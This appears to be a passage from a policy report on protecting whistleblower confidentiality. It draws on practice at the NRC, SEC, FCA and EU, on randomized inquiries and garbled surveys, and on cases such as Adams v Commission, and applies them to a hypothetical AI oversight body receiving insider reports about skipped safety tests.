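The inspection meant the case no longer depended on Cheung's word. In January 2016, CMS told Theranos that problems at the laboratory put patients in immediate jeopardy. In July, it announced that it would revoke the laboratory's certificate and ban the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, from owning or running a laboratory for two years.

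The earlier inspection, in 2013, had missed the main problem. Former employees said the inspector saw the upstairs laboratory, which used ordinary commercial machines, but not the downstairs room with Theranos's own devices. Managers had told staff not to enter or leave that room during the visit. An insider could have suggested that the inspector ask to see every room where staff tested patients' blood. Any inspector might ask that, so the question wouldn't have pointed to anyone.

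### Asking a whole industry

The FCA supervises tens of thousands of firms, so it can hide a question about one of them by putting the same question to many. In 2024 it asked more than a thousand wholesale banks, brokers and insurers for figures on bullying, harassment and similar misconduct among their staff. If an employee of one of these firms had just reported harassment to the FCA, the firm would have had little reason to connect the survey with the report.

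Large reviews can be slow. In January 2024 the FCA began looking into commissions that had given car dealers a reason to charge customers more interest on loans. It planned to announce its next steps that September, but postponed this until the following May, partly because lenders were struggling to produce old records. Customers' complaints had prompted this review, so there was no insider to protect, but a review this slow would come too late for an insider worried about a launch next month.

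The FCA can also order a single firm to pay for a report by an outside expert, known as a skilled person, whom the FCA either approves or appoints itself. An expert who spends months reading a firm's files can examine the one relevant to the insider's concern along with hundreds of others. This saves the regulator's staff a lot of work, but it is slow, and a consultancy doing the review may hope to win later work from the firm.

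The written terms of the expert's work need as much care as a letter. In the weapons-test example, "review launch approvals since January" would be safe, but "review the decision of 4 March" could point to the source. The expert usually doesn't need to see the insider's report. If the expert's first draft has a long chapter on one meeting and two pages on everything else, the company will guess what the regulator wanted.

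There are only a few frontier developers, so an AI oversight body could easily write to all of them. This would hide the source less well than the FCA's approach, because a company that had just skipped a test might find the timing suspicious even if five competitors received the same letter. The oversight body would also have to actually send every letter, because lawyers at different companies know each other and one phone call could reveal that nobody else had received one. It would then have to read every answer, but that may be worthwhile anyway, since another developer may have skipped the test too.

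### When there is no time to hide the report

Suppose an insider tells the regulator on Tuesday that her company will release an untested model on Friday. The next routine inspection is in March, and a letter to the whole industry would take weeks. Almost anything the regulator does before Friday will cast suspicion on the six people who know about the test.

If a report raises what the NRC calls an overriding safety issue, staff normally phone the company with their request and confirm it in writing afterwards, even if the letter could identify the source. They try to tell the source but don't wait for a reply. If the review board can't meet in time, managers act first and the board meets later.

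A source with a written confidentiality agreement normally gets a chance to object to the request, but the NRC can go ahead anyway. It accepts that an urgent question may let the company work out who reported. Even in an emergency, though, the NRC's manual requires the source's consent or a decision by the commissioners before the agency tells the company her name.

This seems right for a reactor that may be about to leak, because the people who live nearby never agreed to risk their lives to protect a stranger's job. The serious counterargument is that if the regulator exposes one source, other insiders will hear about it and may keep quiet about the next danger. The regulator should accept that risk when many lives are in danger this week, but protect the source when the concern is a late document or a minor breach.

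The NRC's definition of an overriding safety issue is too broad for an AI oversight body to copy. It covers even a potential threat, as long as it is immediate or significant. Many serious reports about an AI model could meet that standard, and officials in a hurry would be tempted to use the exception often. A narrower rule would allow the exception only if the harm could happen before a slower method worked and the fast question had a real chance of preventing it.

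If the regulator cannot delay a release and the company is unlikely to do so voluntarily, a phone call on Wednesday could expose the source without making anyone safer. Before calling, officials should find out whether another authority has the power to delay the release.

If the oversight body's staff do decide to call the company, they can still reduce the risk of exposing the source. They can ask for all the pre-release test results instead of naming the missing test. They can tell the source when they will call, so that she can speak to a lawyer beforehand. If a nuclear worker reasonably fears retaliation and is willing to be identified, the NRC can warn senior managers that it is watching. An AI oversight body could put a warning against searching for sources in every letter it sends, including routine ones, so that the warning wouldn't suggest there was a source.

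The regulator should raise this possibility when the report arrives. A good form would include the question, "If the only way to stop this might identify you, do you want us to go ahead?" Someone who has contacted a regulator three days before a launch may well say yes. If the regulator would go ahead even when the answer is no, it should say so on the form before she writes anything else.

### Is hiding the reason unfair to the company?

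A company can reasonably complain that it can't answer an accusation it hasn't seen. Suppose an insider reports that a team dropped a weapons test, but an outside evaluator ran it afterward. If officials had mentioned the accusation, the head of the launch could have sent them the results the same day. Instead, her staff spend three weeks collecting checklists. If the regulator has written to the whole industry, companies that nobody accused have to do the same work.

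These are real drawbacks, but at this stage the regulator is only asking questions. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Morton Salt* decision lets an American agency ask for records without suspecting anyone, so the company has no general right to hear about a tip first. The company also knows the subject of the inquiry and can volunteer an explanation. Like an accused manager, it should see the evidence before the regulator moves towards a penalty.

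Lying about why an inquiry was opened is much harder to defend than keeping quiet about it. Reuters reported in 2013 that a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration was passing tips from wiretaps and informants to other agents, who were told to hide where the tips came from. Agents would invent a different starting point for the case, such as a traffic stop. This is called parallel construction. Defendants who don't know about a tip can't challenge how the government got it, and some prosecutors and judges didn't know about the tips either.

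Independently finding a fact that an insider reported can look like using a cover story to hide the source. To avoid a cover story, the regulator must give a reason for asking that is true and sufficient by itself. An official can test the reason by imagining that the company reads the whole file a year later. "You published results for your last three models but not for this one" would still be a good reason. "Your company came up in a random draw" would be a lie unless there had been a draw. The regulator should also keep an accurate internal record of how the inquiry began, in case a judge needs to examine it in private.

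A regulator can reduce the burden on the company by asking only for records that already exist and by limiting the dates. It can also let the company propose a narrower request, but a lawyer may offer to drop one category of documents after another and notice which one the official won't give up. Before the first call, officials should therefore choose two or three categories to insist on, only one of which contains the document they want.

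## Using random and scheduled inquiries to hide which ones began with a report

If a regulator questions companies only after insider reports, any company it questions can infer that somebody has talked. The International Labour Organization's *Convention (No. 81) concerning Labour Inspection in Industry and Commerce* (1947) forbids inspectors to give an employer any hint that a visit followed a complaint. Inspectors who visit only after complaints can't obey that rule, because every visit reveals that there was one.

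Britain's Financial Reporting Review Panel, a watchdog for company accounts, once had no authority to examine a company's annual report unless someone had lodged a specific complaint, according to The CFO, a magazine for finance directors. Hansard's *Companies Annual Earnings* records a minister telling Parliament in December 2003 that the panel would start selecting some accounts itself. Once it did, a company that heard from the panel could no longer be sure that anyone had complained.

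### How much cover routine inquiries give

Suppose that in any quarter there is a probability p that an insider reports a certain company, and that a report always leads to an inquiry. If nobody reports the company, the regulator draws lots and opens an inquiry anyway with probability q. The probability of a report-led inquiry is then p, and the probability of a routine one is (1 − p)q. A company that receives an inquiry knows that one of these has happened, so the probability that the inquiry began with a report is

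p / (p + (1 − p)q)

The table applies this to a regulator that supervises ten companies, each with a 10 percent chance of being reported in any quarter, so the regulator can expect four inquiries a year that begin with a report.

| q | Probability that an inquiry began with a report | Routine inquiries per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 53% | 3.6 |
| 0.2 | 36% | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 18% | 18 |
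| 1 | 10% | 36 |

The first few routine inquiries do the most to hide reports. About seven a year cut the company's belief that a given inquiry began with a report from 100 to 36 percent, and it takes another eleven to halve that. A regulator can also start from the level of belief it is willing to accept. Keeping it at one in four requires three routine inquiries for every report-led one.

Random and scheduled inquiries add to the protection that careful wording gives sources. In the earlier example with 40 possible sources, a q of 0.2 cuts each objector's share of the suspicion from 17 to 6 percent.

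Here p is the company's own estimate of the chance of a report, and it rises when the company has done something worth reporting. Managers who have just dropped a weapons test over two colleagues' objections might put the chance of a report that quarter at 50 percent. An inquiry then raises their estimate to 83 percent if q, the chance of an inquiry without a report, is 0.2, and to 67 percent if q is 0.5. Their estimate stays at 50 percent only if q is 1, meaning every company gets an inquiry every quarter.

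Scheduled inquiries can hide a report only if it can wait for the next scheduled visit. Inquiries chosen by lot can begin in any week, so they can also hide urgent reports. The regulator has to keep the result of each draw secret until it sends the letter announcing the inquiry, since a company that knew it hadn't been drawn would know that a report had prompted the inquiry.

### How a specific question destroys the cover

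The formula assumes that the company learns nothing from the inquiry except that it has begun. Suppose an official writes to ask why the team cancelled the test planned for 4 March. Perhaps one routine inquiry in a thousand would include that question. Multiplying q by 1/1,000 in the formula then puts the company's belief that a report prompted the inquiry above 99 percent, even when q is 1. An oversight body could not realistically run enough routine inquiries to offset a question that only a tipped-off official would be likely to ask.

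An oversight body has to open a report-led inquiry with the same list of questions it uses for routine ones, and the list has to be broad enough to cover the relevant document.

Follow-up questions can also suggest that an inquiry began with a report. Accountancy Age's *One in seven accounts faces FRC scrutiny* reported that ten of the first 70 reviews the British panel started itself led to letters asking companies to clarify their accounts. If one routine inquiry in seven led to a second letter but every report-led one did, then with q at 0.5 the second letter would raise a company's belief that a report prompted the inquiry from 18 to 61 percent. The regulator can reduce this effect by picking several routine inquiries at random for follow-up.

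### Threats made before anyone reports

A company can also frighten people out of reporting in the first place, and a regulator that reacts very predictably to reports makes this easier. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, analyse this as a game with three players, who here correspond to a regulator, a manager who may be breaking the rules, and an engineer who knows about it. The regulator can't verify the engineer's report, and the manager can threaten to punish the engineer if the regulator steps in.

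Suppose the manager tells her that she will lose her job if the regulator asks about the launch. If the regulator acts on every report and never acts otherwise, reporting raises her chance of dismissal from zero to 100 percent. As long as she keeps quiet, no inquiry comes and the manager never has to carry out his threat.

Now suppose the regulator also opens an inquiry in 40 percent of the quarters when nobody has reported. The engineer can then be dismissed even if she stays silent, so reporting adds only 60 percentage points to her risk. The manager's threat also becomes harder to sustain. To keep it credible, he would have to dismiss loyal engineers whenever the regulator picked his company at random, and good engineers are hard to replace. This is why Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that a regulator's actions must not track reports too closely, or people will stop reporting.

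A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence of good behaviour, since a company can also keep complaints low by threatening insiders. If a regulator starts punishing companies more often and complaints then fall, it can't tell whether companies are behaving better or insiders have become more afraid.

*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) summarises the model's two-stage method for estimating how much misconduct there is. The regulator begins with little enforcement and blurs the link between reports and action until people are willing to complain. It then increases enforcement while keeping the link equally blurred. It might start by opening inquiries after 20 percent of reports and in 5 percent of quarters without a report, then raise these figures to 80 and 20 percent. In both stages an inquiry is four times as likely after a report as without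 one, so it gives the manager equally strong evidence that somebody talked. The regulator can then use changes in the number of complaints to calculate bounds on the amount of misconduct, even if some complaints are malicious.

Ignoring four in five reports may be tolerable when they concern late paperwork, but it would be reckless when they warn of a dangerous launch. An AI oversight body should act on every credible warning of serious harm, and hide which inquiries began with a report only by adding routine ones.

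There is some evidence that inquiries not prompted by a report encourage people to come forward. It comes from Brazil, where the federal government chose municipalities by lottery for anti-corruption audits. Muço (2019), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, compared the timing of the audits with complaints to the federal audit office between 2000 and 2012. As soon as the government announced an audit, the likelihood of a complaint from that municipality rose to three or four times its earlier average. The rise was more than twice as large in the third of municipalities where auditors found the most corruption as in the third where they found the least.

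People may have felt safer because an audit was coming anyway, or they may have thought someone would finally listen. Muço mentions both explanations, and the figures don't separate them. Under either one, an AI oversight body could benefit from advertising its reporting inbox whenever it announces a routine inspection. An insider who writes in after the announcement is also unusually well protected, because the company knows her report didn't cause the visit.

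### Surveys in which a "yes" proves nothing

A regulator can obscure people's answers as well as its own actions. In a garbled survey, the software leaves every "yes" unchanged and changes a fixed share of the "no" answers to "yes". If the records leak, anyone with a "yes" beside their name can say the software put it there.

In an older method, which goes back to the statistician Stanley Warner's work in 1965, respondents randomize their own answers. People might roll a die in private, say "yes" on a one or a two whatever the truth, and answer honestly on any other number. But a frightened person who rolls a one can still say "no". If enough people do this, most of the remaining "yes" answers are true, and saying "yes" becomes dangerous again. When software adds the false "yes" answers instead, they continue even if every respondent says "no".

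Boudreau and colleagues tested the software method at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh whose managers wanted to know how supervisors were treating staff. Interviewers phoned 2,245 workers from two plants outside working hours and asked whether their direct supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The researchers randomly assigned about half the workers to direct questions and the rest to a garbled survey that changed 20 percent of "no" answers to "yes". They later discarded the answers of one underage worker and the surveys of an interviewer who hadn't followed the garbling procedure, which left 2,143 workers.

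The researchers corrected the garbled results for the false "yes" answers, then compared them with the rates under direct questioning.

| Type of harassment | Rate with direct questions | Rise with garbling, in percentage points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 | 45% |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 | 290% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 | 271% |

The relative increases for physical and sexual harassment look large because so few workers reported either when asked directly. In all three rows, garbling led roughly one more worker in 22 to say "yes", which is still a large effect for a change in how a survey records answers. Leaving out questions about the worker's team and supervisor, or having the interviewer chat with the worker first, made no clear difference overall.

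Confusion could explain some of the extra "yes" answers, since the workers averaged fewer than seven years of schooling. About 9 percent of those in the garbled survey got at least one of two test questions about it wrong. When the researchers counted all of these workers as having said "no", the rises shrank only to between 3.6 and 3.8 points.

Simple reassurance is harder to rule out, because the script for the garbled survey also told workers that the system made it "safe to report an issue". However, the two groups gave similar answers to a later sensitive question that interviewers asked everyone directly, and general reassurance should have affected those answers too. Boudreau and colleagues accept that this doesn't settle the matter and suggest a trial with the same script but only one forced "yes" in a hundred.

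The survey also had no consequences for any particular supervisor, since the company's managers saw only totals. People might answer differently if a "yes" could start an investigation, and some might use the cover to attack a rival.

Escrows hold a report until a second one matches it. Among teams with at least one worker willing to report sexual harassment, only 8 percent had a second. For threats, the figure was 17 percent. An employer using an escrow would therefore have missed most of these cases.

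### A safety team of thirty

Suppose an oversight body asks the 30 members of an AI company's safety team whether anyone has pressed them to skip a required test. Three answer "yes", and the software changes each "no" to "yes" with a probability of 20 percent. On average, this adds 5.4 false "yes" answers from the other 27 people, for an expected total of 8.4. The chance that a given "yes" is true is therefore 3/8.4, or 36 percent. The formula for mixed inquiries gives the same result, with 3/30 as p and the 20 percent flip rate as q.

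To estimate the number of true "yes" answers, officials subtract 20 percent of the team from the recorded total and divide by the share of "no" answers that the software leaves alone:

(8.4 − 0.2 × 30) / 0.8 = 3

The estimate is right on average, but any single survey may be far off. The number of false answers has a standard deviation of √(27 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 2.1, and dividing by 0.8 gives the estimate a standard error of 2.6. Officials who get an estimate of three can't be confident that the true number is above zero, because the software would still record eight or more "yes" answers about a quarter of the time if nobody on the team had said "yes".

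Fixing the number of flips in advance makes the estimate much more precise. The software can choose six of the 30 people at random before the survey and record "yes" for them whatever they say. The only uncertainty left is how many of the three true "yes" answers come from those six, so the standard error falls to about 0.8. But this weakens the protection. Someone who knows that the software planted exactly six "yes" answers and sees nine can be certain that at least three people said "yes".

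Garbling has a worse weakness in small teams, because the software never changes a "yes" to a "no". If the company obtained the individual answers, it could rule out everyone with a recorded "no", which would shrink the group of possible sources from 30 to eight or nine. Some of those people would also be less protected than others. If managers already thought there was a 50 percent chance that a known objector would say "yes", a recorded "yes" would raise their estimate to 83 percent. The oversight body should therefore give the company only totals, preferably for groups much larger than 30.

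In a company of 3,000 where 300 people want to say "yes", the standard error is only 26, even without fixing the number of flips. A survey of that size could show that pressure to skip tests was common, which would give officials a true reason for a broad inquiry without pointing to anyone in particular. It couldn't show which test a team had skipped, and it would be useless for a fact known to only six people. Staff would also have to believe that the software worked as described, so it would be better for an independent organisation they trust to run the survey than for their employer to do so.

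### Cost, innocent companies and divided attention

Routine inquiries take a lot of staff time for a small regulator. If each one takes two officials two weeks, the 18 a year needed at q = 0.5 would take one person about a year and a half. A regulator that watches only a handful of companies might do better to send them all the same short request every quarter, which makes q equal to 1 at the first stage, and then choose a few answers at random for closer study.

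Companies that have done nothing wrong will object that they are bearing the burden of protecting insiders at other firms. They have a point, and the regulator can reduce that burden by starting with documents it already holds. The British panel planned to review about 300 sets of accounts in a year, but reviewing published accounts requires almost no work from a company unless the panel writes to it, and 60 of the first 70 reviews produced no letter. The panel also kept the companies' names secret so that nobody would mistake a review for an accusation.

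Time spent on routine inquiries isn't wasted if they find or deter misconduct. J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*, which describes a study of 1,949 municipalities, reports that the audits reduced corruption in the long run. A regulator that opened random inquiries only to hide the ones that began with a report would lose this benefit. Its staff would soon stop reading the answers, and companies would notice which inquiries were serious.

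The most worrying objection is that officials busy with random checks will get to an urgent warning too late. A report about a launch due in days should never wait for the next random selection. The regulator should keep some staff free for urgent reports, even if this means fewer routine inquiries and less cover for other sources.

Even when checks are random, companies can learn which subjects they cover and misbehave elsewhere. Lauletta, Rossi and Ruzzier, in *Playing Whac-a-mole in the Fight Against Corruption*, warn that corrupt officials can switch to offences that an audit programme doesn't cover. An AI company that received the same questions about weapons tests every quarter might run those tests perfectly but cut corners on cybersecurity. Changing some of the subjects each time makes this harder. It also means a question about security won't look unusual after an insider reports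 a security problem.

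## Keeping the source's identity out of files, courts and public records

Even if the regulator opens its inquiry into the skipped weapons test without exposing the source, anyone who later sees the file could learn who made the report. The inquiry may last two years, and investigators, lawyers, another agency, a judge and members of the public may all ask to see the file. If the regulator seeks a penalty, the company will have a right to see some of it.

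### Who can open the file

The official who takes a confidential report is usually the first to learn the source's name. That official can keep the name, contact details and original report in a locked file, and use a case number everywhere else. The NRC limits the use of names in this way, and also requires staff in the offices most likely to handle reports to take a refresher course every two years.

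Investigators need to know what the source alleges, but they seldom need to know who she is. At the FCA, a specialist whistleblowing team deals with the source and gives the staff who supervise the firm a summary without identifying details. The people who write to the company never see her name or her wording, so they can't repeat them by accident.

But an investigator who doesn't know who the source is can't tell which facts would expose her. He may, for example, ask an innocent question about a spreadsheet that only she used. The intake officer should therefore check every letter, interview plan and exhibit against the source's list of details that would identify her before it leaves the building. A trained deputy should be able to do the same, so that the inquiry doesn't stop when the officer is away.

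Some leaks come from officials who were authorized to have the information. Regulatory Compliance Watch's *SEC whistleblower IDs misused by staff attorney* reports that the SEC's inspector general found that a former enforcement attorney had misused sensitive data on whistleblowers' identities. In a 2009 report, the inspector general found that an SEC attorney had given JPMorgan Chase's lawyers non-public information about a whistleblower, a compliance officer at the bank. According to Compliance Week, the bank's side used the information against him in his case against the company.

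By logging who opens each file, an agency can catch an official who looks up names without a reason. A log can't stop a lawyer who already knows about a source from talking, so the agency can also require a second official's approval before anyone discusses a source with the company.

### What the law lets an agency disclose

No regulator can promise complete secrecy, and the exceptions differ a good deal from one regulator to another.

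The SEC's duty comes from section 21F(h)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act. As the U.S. Code sets it out, the SEC and its staff may not disclose any information that "could reasonably be expected to reveal the identity of a whistleblower". This covers identifying details as well as names. Rule 21F-7, which FindLaw reproduces, has three exceptions:

1. The SEC may disclose the information when a defendant or respondent is entitled to it in a court or administrative action that the SEC has filed. The same applies to a public action by another authority that got the information from the SEC.
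2. The SEC may give the information to the Justice Department, other regulators, state attorneys general conducting criminal investigations, and foreign authorities, if it decides that this is necessary to carry out the Act and protect investors.
3. The SEC may make disclosures that the Privacy Act allows. That law governs federal records about individuals and permits disclosure to Congress or under a court order, for example.

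The statute also leaves the Attorney General free to present the evidence to a grand jury and to share it with potential witnesses or defendants during a criminal investigation. A source could therefore be identified well before any trial.

Rule 21F-7 protects only people who used the SEC's official submission process, so it doesn't cover someone who phones an SEC lawyer she knows. An AI oversight body should start protecting a source as soon as she contacts any of its staff, because a frightened person may not read the instructions first.

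The NRC's directive allows staff to disclose a source's identity outside the agency on any of these grounds:

- The source has clearly said that she doesn't object, and the NRC needs to release her name to evaluate the report or carry out its mission.
- An overriding safety issue makes disclosure necessary.
- A court or the NRC's own tribunal orders it, or the NRC needs to inform Congress or a state or federal agency as part of its legal or public responsibilities.
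- An investigation of deliberate wrongdoing requires it.
- The investigation concerns retaliation.
- The NRC needs the name for an enforcement hearing.
- The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires disclosure.
- The source has acted in a way that defeats the purpose of secrecy, for example by going public.

This list is much longer than the SEC's, and the ground that allows disclosure to inform other agencies is broad. But under the directive, a regional administrator or office director must approve the release of a name. If the source has a confidentiality agreement, the decision goes to the agency's executive director or the commissioners. A junior inspector pressed by a plant manager for a name can therefore truthfully say that he has no power to give it.

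In the EU, Article 16 of the Whistleblower Directive requires member states to keep a source's identity from everyone except the authorised staff who receive or follow up reports, unless she explicitly consents to disclosure. The same protection covers any information that could directly or indirectly reveal who she is. Without her consent, an authority may disclose these details only where EU or national law requires it and disclosure is necessary and proportionate in an investigation by national authorities or in court proceedings, for example to protect the accused's right to a defence.

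The authority must warn the source before it discloses her identity and explain its reasons in writing, unless the warning would jeopardise the investigation or the court case. Rule 21F-7 contains no such duty. A warning gives the source time to object, hire a lawyer or tell her family, and the agency only has to send one letter. An AI oversight body should follow the same rule even where no law requires it.

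The Directive also covers reports that reach the wrong official. Staff who receive one must forward it promptly without changing it, and may not disclose anything that could identify the source.

### Sending the case to another agency

An insider may report a concern about an AI company to the wrong agency. For example, she may tell a consumer protection agency about a weapons test that only a national security agency can act on. If the first agency forwards the whole file, twice as many officials may know her name, and those at the second agency may be bound by different rules.

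The NRC has a simple way to avoid this. Many American states regulate some nuclear materials themselves, and the NRC has to pass them the concerns it receives about their licensees. If the person who raised a concern won't let the NRC share her name with the state, the NRC sends the concern without it and tells her she will have to contact the state herself if she wants a reply.

The SEC can also share the source's name with other authorities. The U.S. Code requires American authorities that receive it to keep it as confidential as the SEC must. Foreign authorities don't automatically have this duty, and instead follow whatever assurances of confidentiality the SEC decided were appropriate. This matters for AI because the same model may be on sale in Brussels, London and California, and officials there will want to share information. The safest practice is to send the facts first, and the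 name only if the other agency explains why it needs the name and the source agrees.

### Public-records requests

Anyone, including the company's lawyers, can file a FOIA request without giving a reason. Exemption 7(D) lets an agency withhold law enforcement records that could reasonably be expected to disclose the identity of a confidential source. In a criminal investigation, it also covers everything the source supplied. A civil regulator can use it to withhold the source's identity, but needs another exemption to withhold information the source supplied that doesn't point to them. Exemption 7(C), which protects personal privacy, may cover some of that information.

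The agency also has to show that the source was confidential. In *U.S. Department of Justice v. Landano* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to presume that everyone who talks to the FBI in a criminal investigation does so in confidence. The agency needs evidence that it promised confidentiality, or that the circumstances implied such a promise. An intake officer can provide that evidence by writing down the promise on the day the source comes forward.

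Refusing to release a record can reveal almost as much as releasing it. An agency normally marks each deletion with the exemption it used, but a company that sees "7(D)" will know there was a confidential source. FOIA lets the agency omit the mark if including it would harm the interest the exemption protects. A company might also ask for all correspondence between the regulator and a named former employee. The regulator should neither confirm nor deny that any exists, whoever the employee is, just as it should when a manager asks about a suspected source.

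The SEC's sources have firmer protection because section 21F(h)(2) itself exempts identifying information from FOIA. The SEC doesn't have to argue about whether a promise existed. The AI laws in California and New York also have public-records exemptions.

### Stanley Adams and Hoffmann-La Roche

Stanley Adams asked the European Commission to keep his name secret, but its officials gave his former employer the means to identify him. In February 1973 Adams, then a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, wrote to the European commissioner for competition that Roche was breaking competition law in its vitamin sales. He marked the letter personal and confidential. He said he would leave the company that year and would then testify under oath in any court.

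The European Court of Justice's judgment in *Adams v Commission* (1985) gives the fullest account of what followed. Adams met two officials in Brussels. He later testified that they had promised not to mention his name during the inquiry, but one of them testified that confidentiality hadn't come up. Adams sent the Commission photocopies of many internal documents, including 14 notes headed "Management Information" and a letter from Roche's chairman to its directors. He left Roche in October 1973 and moved to Italy the following spring.

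In October 1974 Commission officials visited Roche's subsidiaries in Paris and Brussels, hoping to get the same documents from the company. They read passages aloud without showing the pages, but Roche's staff said they knew nothing about the documents. The officials had to either abandon a strong case or show what they had. They covered up handwritten notes and other marks they thought could reveal where the copies came from, then gave the edited copies to Roche's staff, who confirmed that the documents were genuine.

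The first failure was that the officials didn't know who at Roche normally received such documents. Suppose 40 managers received each of three memos, but only five received all three. Anyone who sees the three together can cut the list of suspects from 40 to five, even if the handwriting has been carefully erased. Adams could have told the officials this, but nobody asked him. He later said he hadn't warned them because it had never occurred to him that they would use the documents outside their own offices.

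On 8 November 1974 a Swiss lawyer for Roche visited the Commission to find out how it had obtained the documents. He hinted that if the Commission named its informant, Roche would supply the information the inquiry needed and wouldn't seek a prosecution. Otherwise, Roche would have to file a criminal complaint for economic espionage, and he explained the relevant article of the Swiss criminal code. The Commission's head of competition refused to identify anyone. But the officials thought the threat was a bluff, and nobody tried to warn Adams, the informant.

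Roche filed its complaint on 18 December, after the lawyer had concluded from the copies that Adams was the main suspect. Swiss police arrested Adams on 31 December as he crossed the border with his family, 53 days after the lawyer's visit to Brussels. They held him alone in a cell and didn't let him communicate with his family. They also questioned his wife, who killed herself on 10 January. Adams got out on bail in March. In 1976 a court in Basel convicted him in his absence and gave him a one-year suspended prison sentence.

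The European Court of Justice held that the Commission had a duty to keep his identity secret, even after he left Roche. An offer to testify under a court's protections didn't mean that officials could reveal his name whenever they liked. The Court called it imprudent to hand over the copies without consulting him, but didn't decide whether this alone made the Commission liable. It held the Commission liable for failing to warn him after the lawyer's visit. The Commission didn't have his exact address, but it knew he had planned to open a meat business near Rome and never looked for him.

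The Court then halved his damages. It said that Adams knew best what the documents could reveal but hadn't told the officials, hadn't asked how the inquiry was going, and had gone back to Switzerland without checking whether it was safe. Fabri (2012), in *The Price of Whistle blowing*, calls this outrageous. He argues that an informant has no right to follow a confidential investigation, so the Court shouldn't have blamed Adams for not doing so.

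Fabri is right about that. The Court's point about the documents is stronger, since only Adams knew who else had received them. But an agency handles many sources, and most people become a source only once, so the agency should know which questions to ask. Two rules would probably have prevented the arrest. Officials should never show a company a source's document, edited or not, until the source has had a chance to say what it would reveal. And when a company threatens to find or prosecute a source, they must warn the source that day, so the agency needs a way to reach her even after she has changed jobs.

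### The notebook in the Pipeline case

The SEC investigated Pipeline Trading Systems, which ran a share-trading platform, and settled with it in October 2011. The following April, the Wall Street Journal reported that the agency had inadvertently revealed its source, Peter Earle, a trader whom Pipeline's affiliate Milstream had dismissed. Orrick's *And the Whistle Blows…* gives both dates.

According to the Journal's account, which Compliance Week summarises, an SEC lawyer showed an executive a notebook full of jottings about trades, calls and meetings while questioning him. The executive, who had once supervised Earle, recognised Earle's handwriting and later told colleagues, "Pete's the whistleblower."

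George Canellos, who ran the SEC's New York office, replied that there had been no slip. Brown's *The SEC and Whitleblowers* reprints his letter, in which he wrote that the lawyer had discussed the notebook with his supervisor beforehand. The SEC had obtained the notes of all six or so Milstream traders and used other traders' notes in the same interview. Several witnesses had also volunteered that Earle had gone to the SEC, but the agency had declined to confirm it.

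If this is accurate, the notebook did less damage than the headline suggested. Using several traders' notes was also a sensible way to hide which trader's notes mattered. But Canellos doesn't say in his letter who supplied Earle's notebook. If the company had handed over all six traders' notes, the executive should have learned nothing from seeing one of them. But if Earle had taken his notebook with him when he left, its presence in the room showed that he had given it to the SEC, even if the other traders' notes were there too. An exhibit in someone's handwriting is also stronger evidence that he has talked than a rumour is.

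Before each interview, an official who knows the source's identity should check where every exhibit came from and allow only copies that the company or a third party produced. In the weapons-test case, an investigator who wants to ask about a launch checklist should use the copy with the company's own page numbers. If the company hasn't produced that document, the investigator should request it as part of a broad category and postpone the question.

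Supervisors had approved the notebook, so a rule requiring only approval wouldn't have helped. The person giving approval needs a specific question to answer, such as "Could the company have expected us to get this from anyone but the source?"

### What the accused has a right to see

In *Hoffmann-La Roche v Commission* (1979), the appeal against the vitamin decision, the European Court of Justice held that a company facing a fine must be able to comment on the alleged facts and on the documents the Commission uses against it. This explains why the officials in 1974 were so anxious for Roche to authenticate the copies, since they couldn't fine the company based on papers it had never seen.

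The right covers the evidence for a penalty, but not automatically the tip that told officials where to look. Under *Criminal Proceedings Against Zwartveld and Others* (1990), EU institutions can sometimes withhold documents from a national court to protect other people's rights, but they must give the Court of Justice enough information to judge whether the refusal is justified. This lets a judge check that an agency is protecting a person and not hiding its own mistake.

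American courts call the corresponding rule the informer's privilege, although the privilege belongs to the government. The leading case is *Roviaro v. United States* (1957). An informer whom prosecutors called John Doe drove to meet Albert Roviaro in Chicago while a police officer hid in the boot of Doe's car. Roviaro put a package of heroin in the car. At trial the government refused to identify Doe.

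The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It accepted that the government may normally withhold the identity of people who report crimes, because others would otherwise stop reporting them. But this privilege doesn't cover the contents of a message that wouldn't reveal who sent it, and it ends once the people who would resent the informer know who he is. It also gives way when his identity is relevant and helpful to the defence, or essential to a fair decision. If the government still refuses to name him, the judge may dismiss the case.

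The Court declined to set a fixed rule for that last limit and told judges to balance the public's interest in receiving information against the defendant's need to prepare a defence. Doe was the only other participant in the deal, so only he could have contradicted the officers about it. Since then, American courts have been much more willing to protect someone who only supplied a tip.

An AI insider may be both a tipster and a witness. For example, an engineer who reports a skipped weapons test may also have attended the meeting where the team decided to skip it. Whether she can stay out of court depends on what the regulator has to prove.

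| What the regulator has to prove | Evidence that may be enough without the source | When it may need the source |
|---|---|---|
| The company skipped a required test | Test logs, launch checklist, list of results | The company kept no records, or deleted them |
| A manager knew | Emails, minutes, other people at the meeting | The manager told only the source |
| The company misled the regulator | The company's statement and its own later records | The only accurate record is a copy that the source took |
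| The company punished the source | Emails about a search for the source | Almost always, because the case is about what happened to her |

Regulators can gather much of the evidence without relying on the source's report if they begin early. They can demand logs while the logs still exist, and ask everyone who attended a relevant meeting the same questions under oath. If nine people attended, the source testifies as one of nine witnesses, and the case can use her testimony without revealing that she had already given the regulator the same information. Officials should never ask any of the witnesses whether they contacted the regulator. The company's lawyer may be sitting beside the source when she testifies, so officials should tell her in advance which subjects will come up.

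This arrangement becomes less fair if her motives matter. Suppose only the source says the manager ordered the team to drop the test, and the other eight say he never mentioned it. The company would want to know that she had complained to the regulator months earlier, perhaps after losing a promotion. If the regulator's case depends on her word, the company should be able to challenge it. MoloLamken's *Can SEC whistleblowers remain anonymous?* warns that the government may need to call a whistleblower as a witness. In an American criminal trial, the defence can then demand her earlier statements on the subject of her testimony.

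A source may also say something that helps the accused, for example that the manager was on leave that week. American prosecutors must disclose evidence favourable to a defendant and important to the case, and any regulator should do the same. The regulator can often disclose such a fact without revealing where it came from, by telling the company which dates to check in its own calendar.

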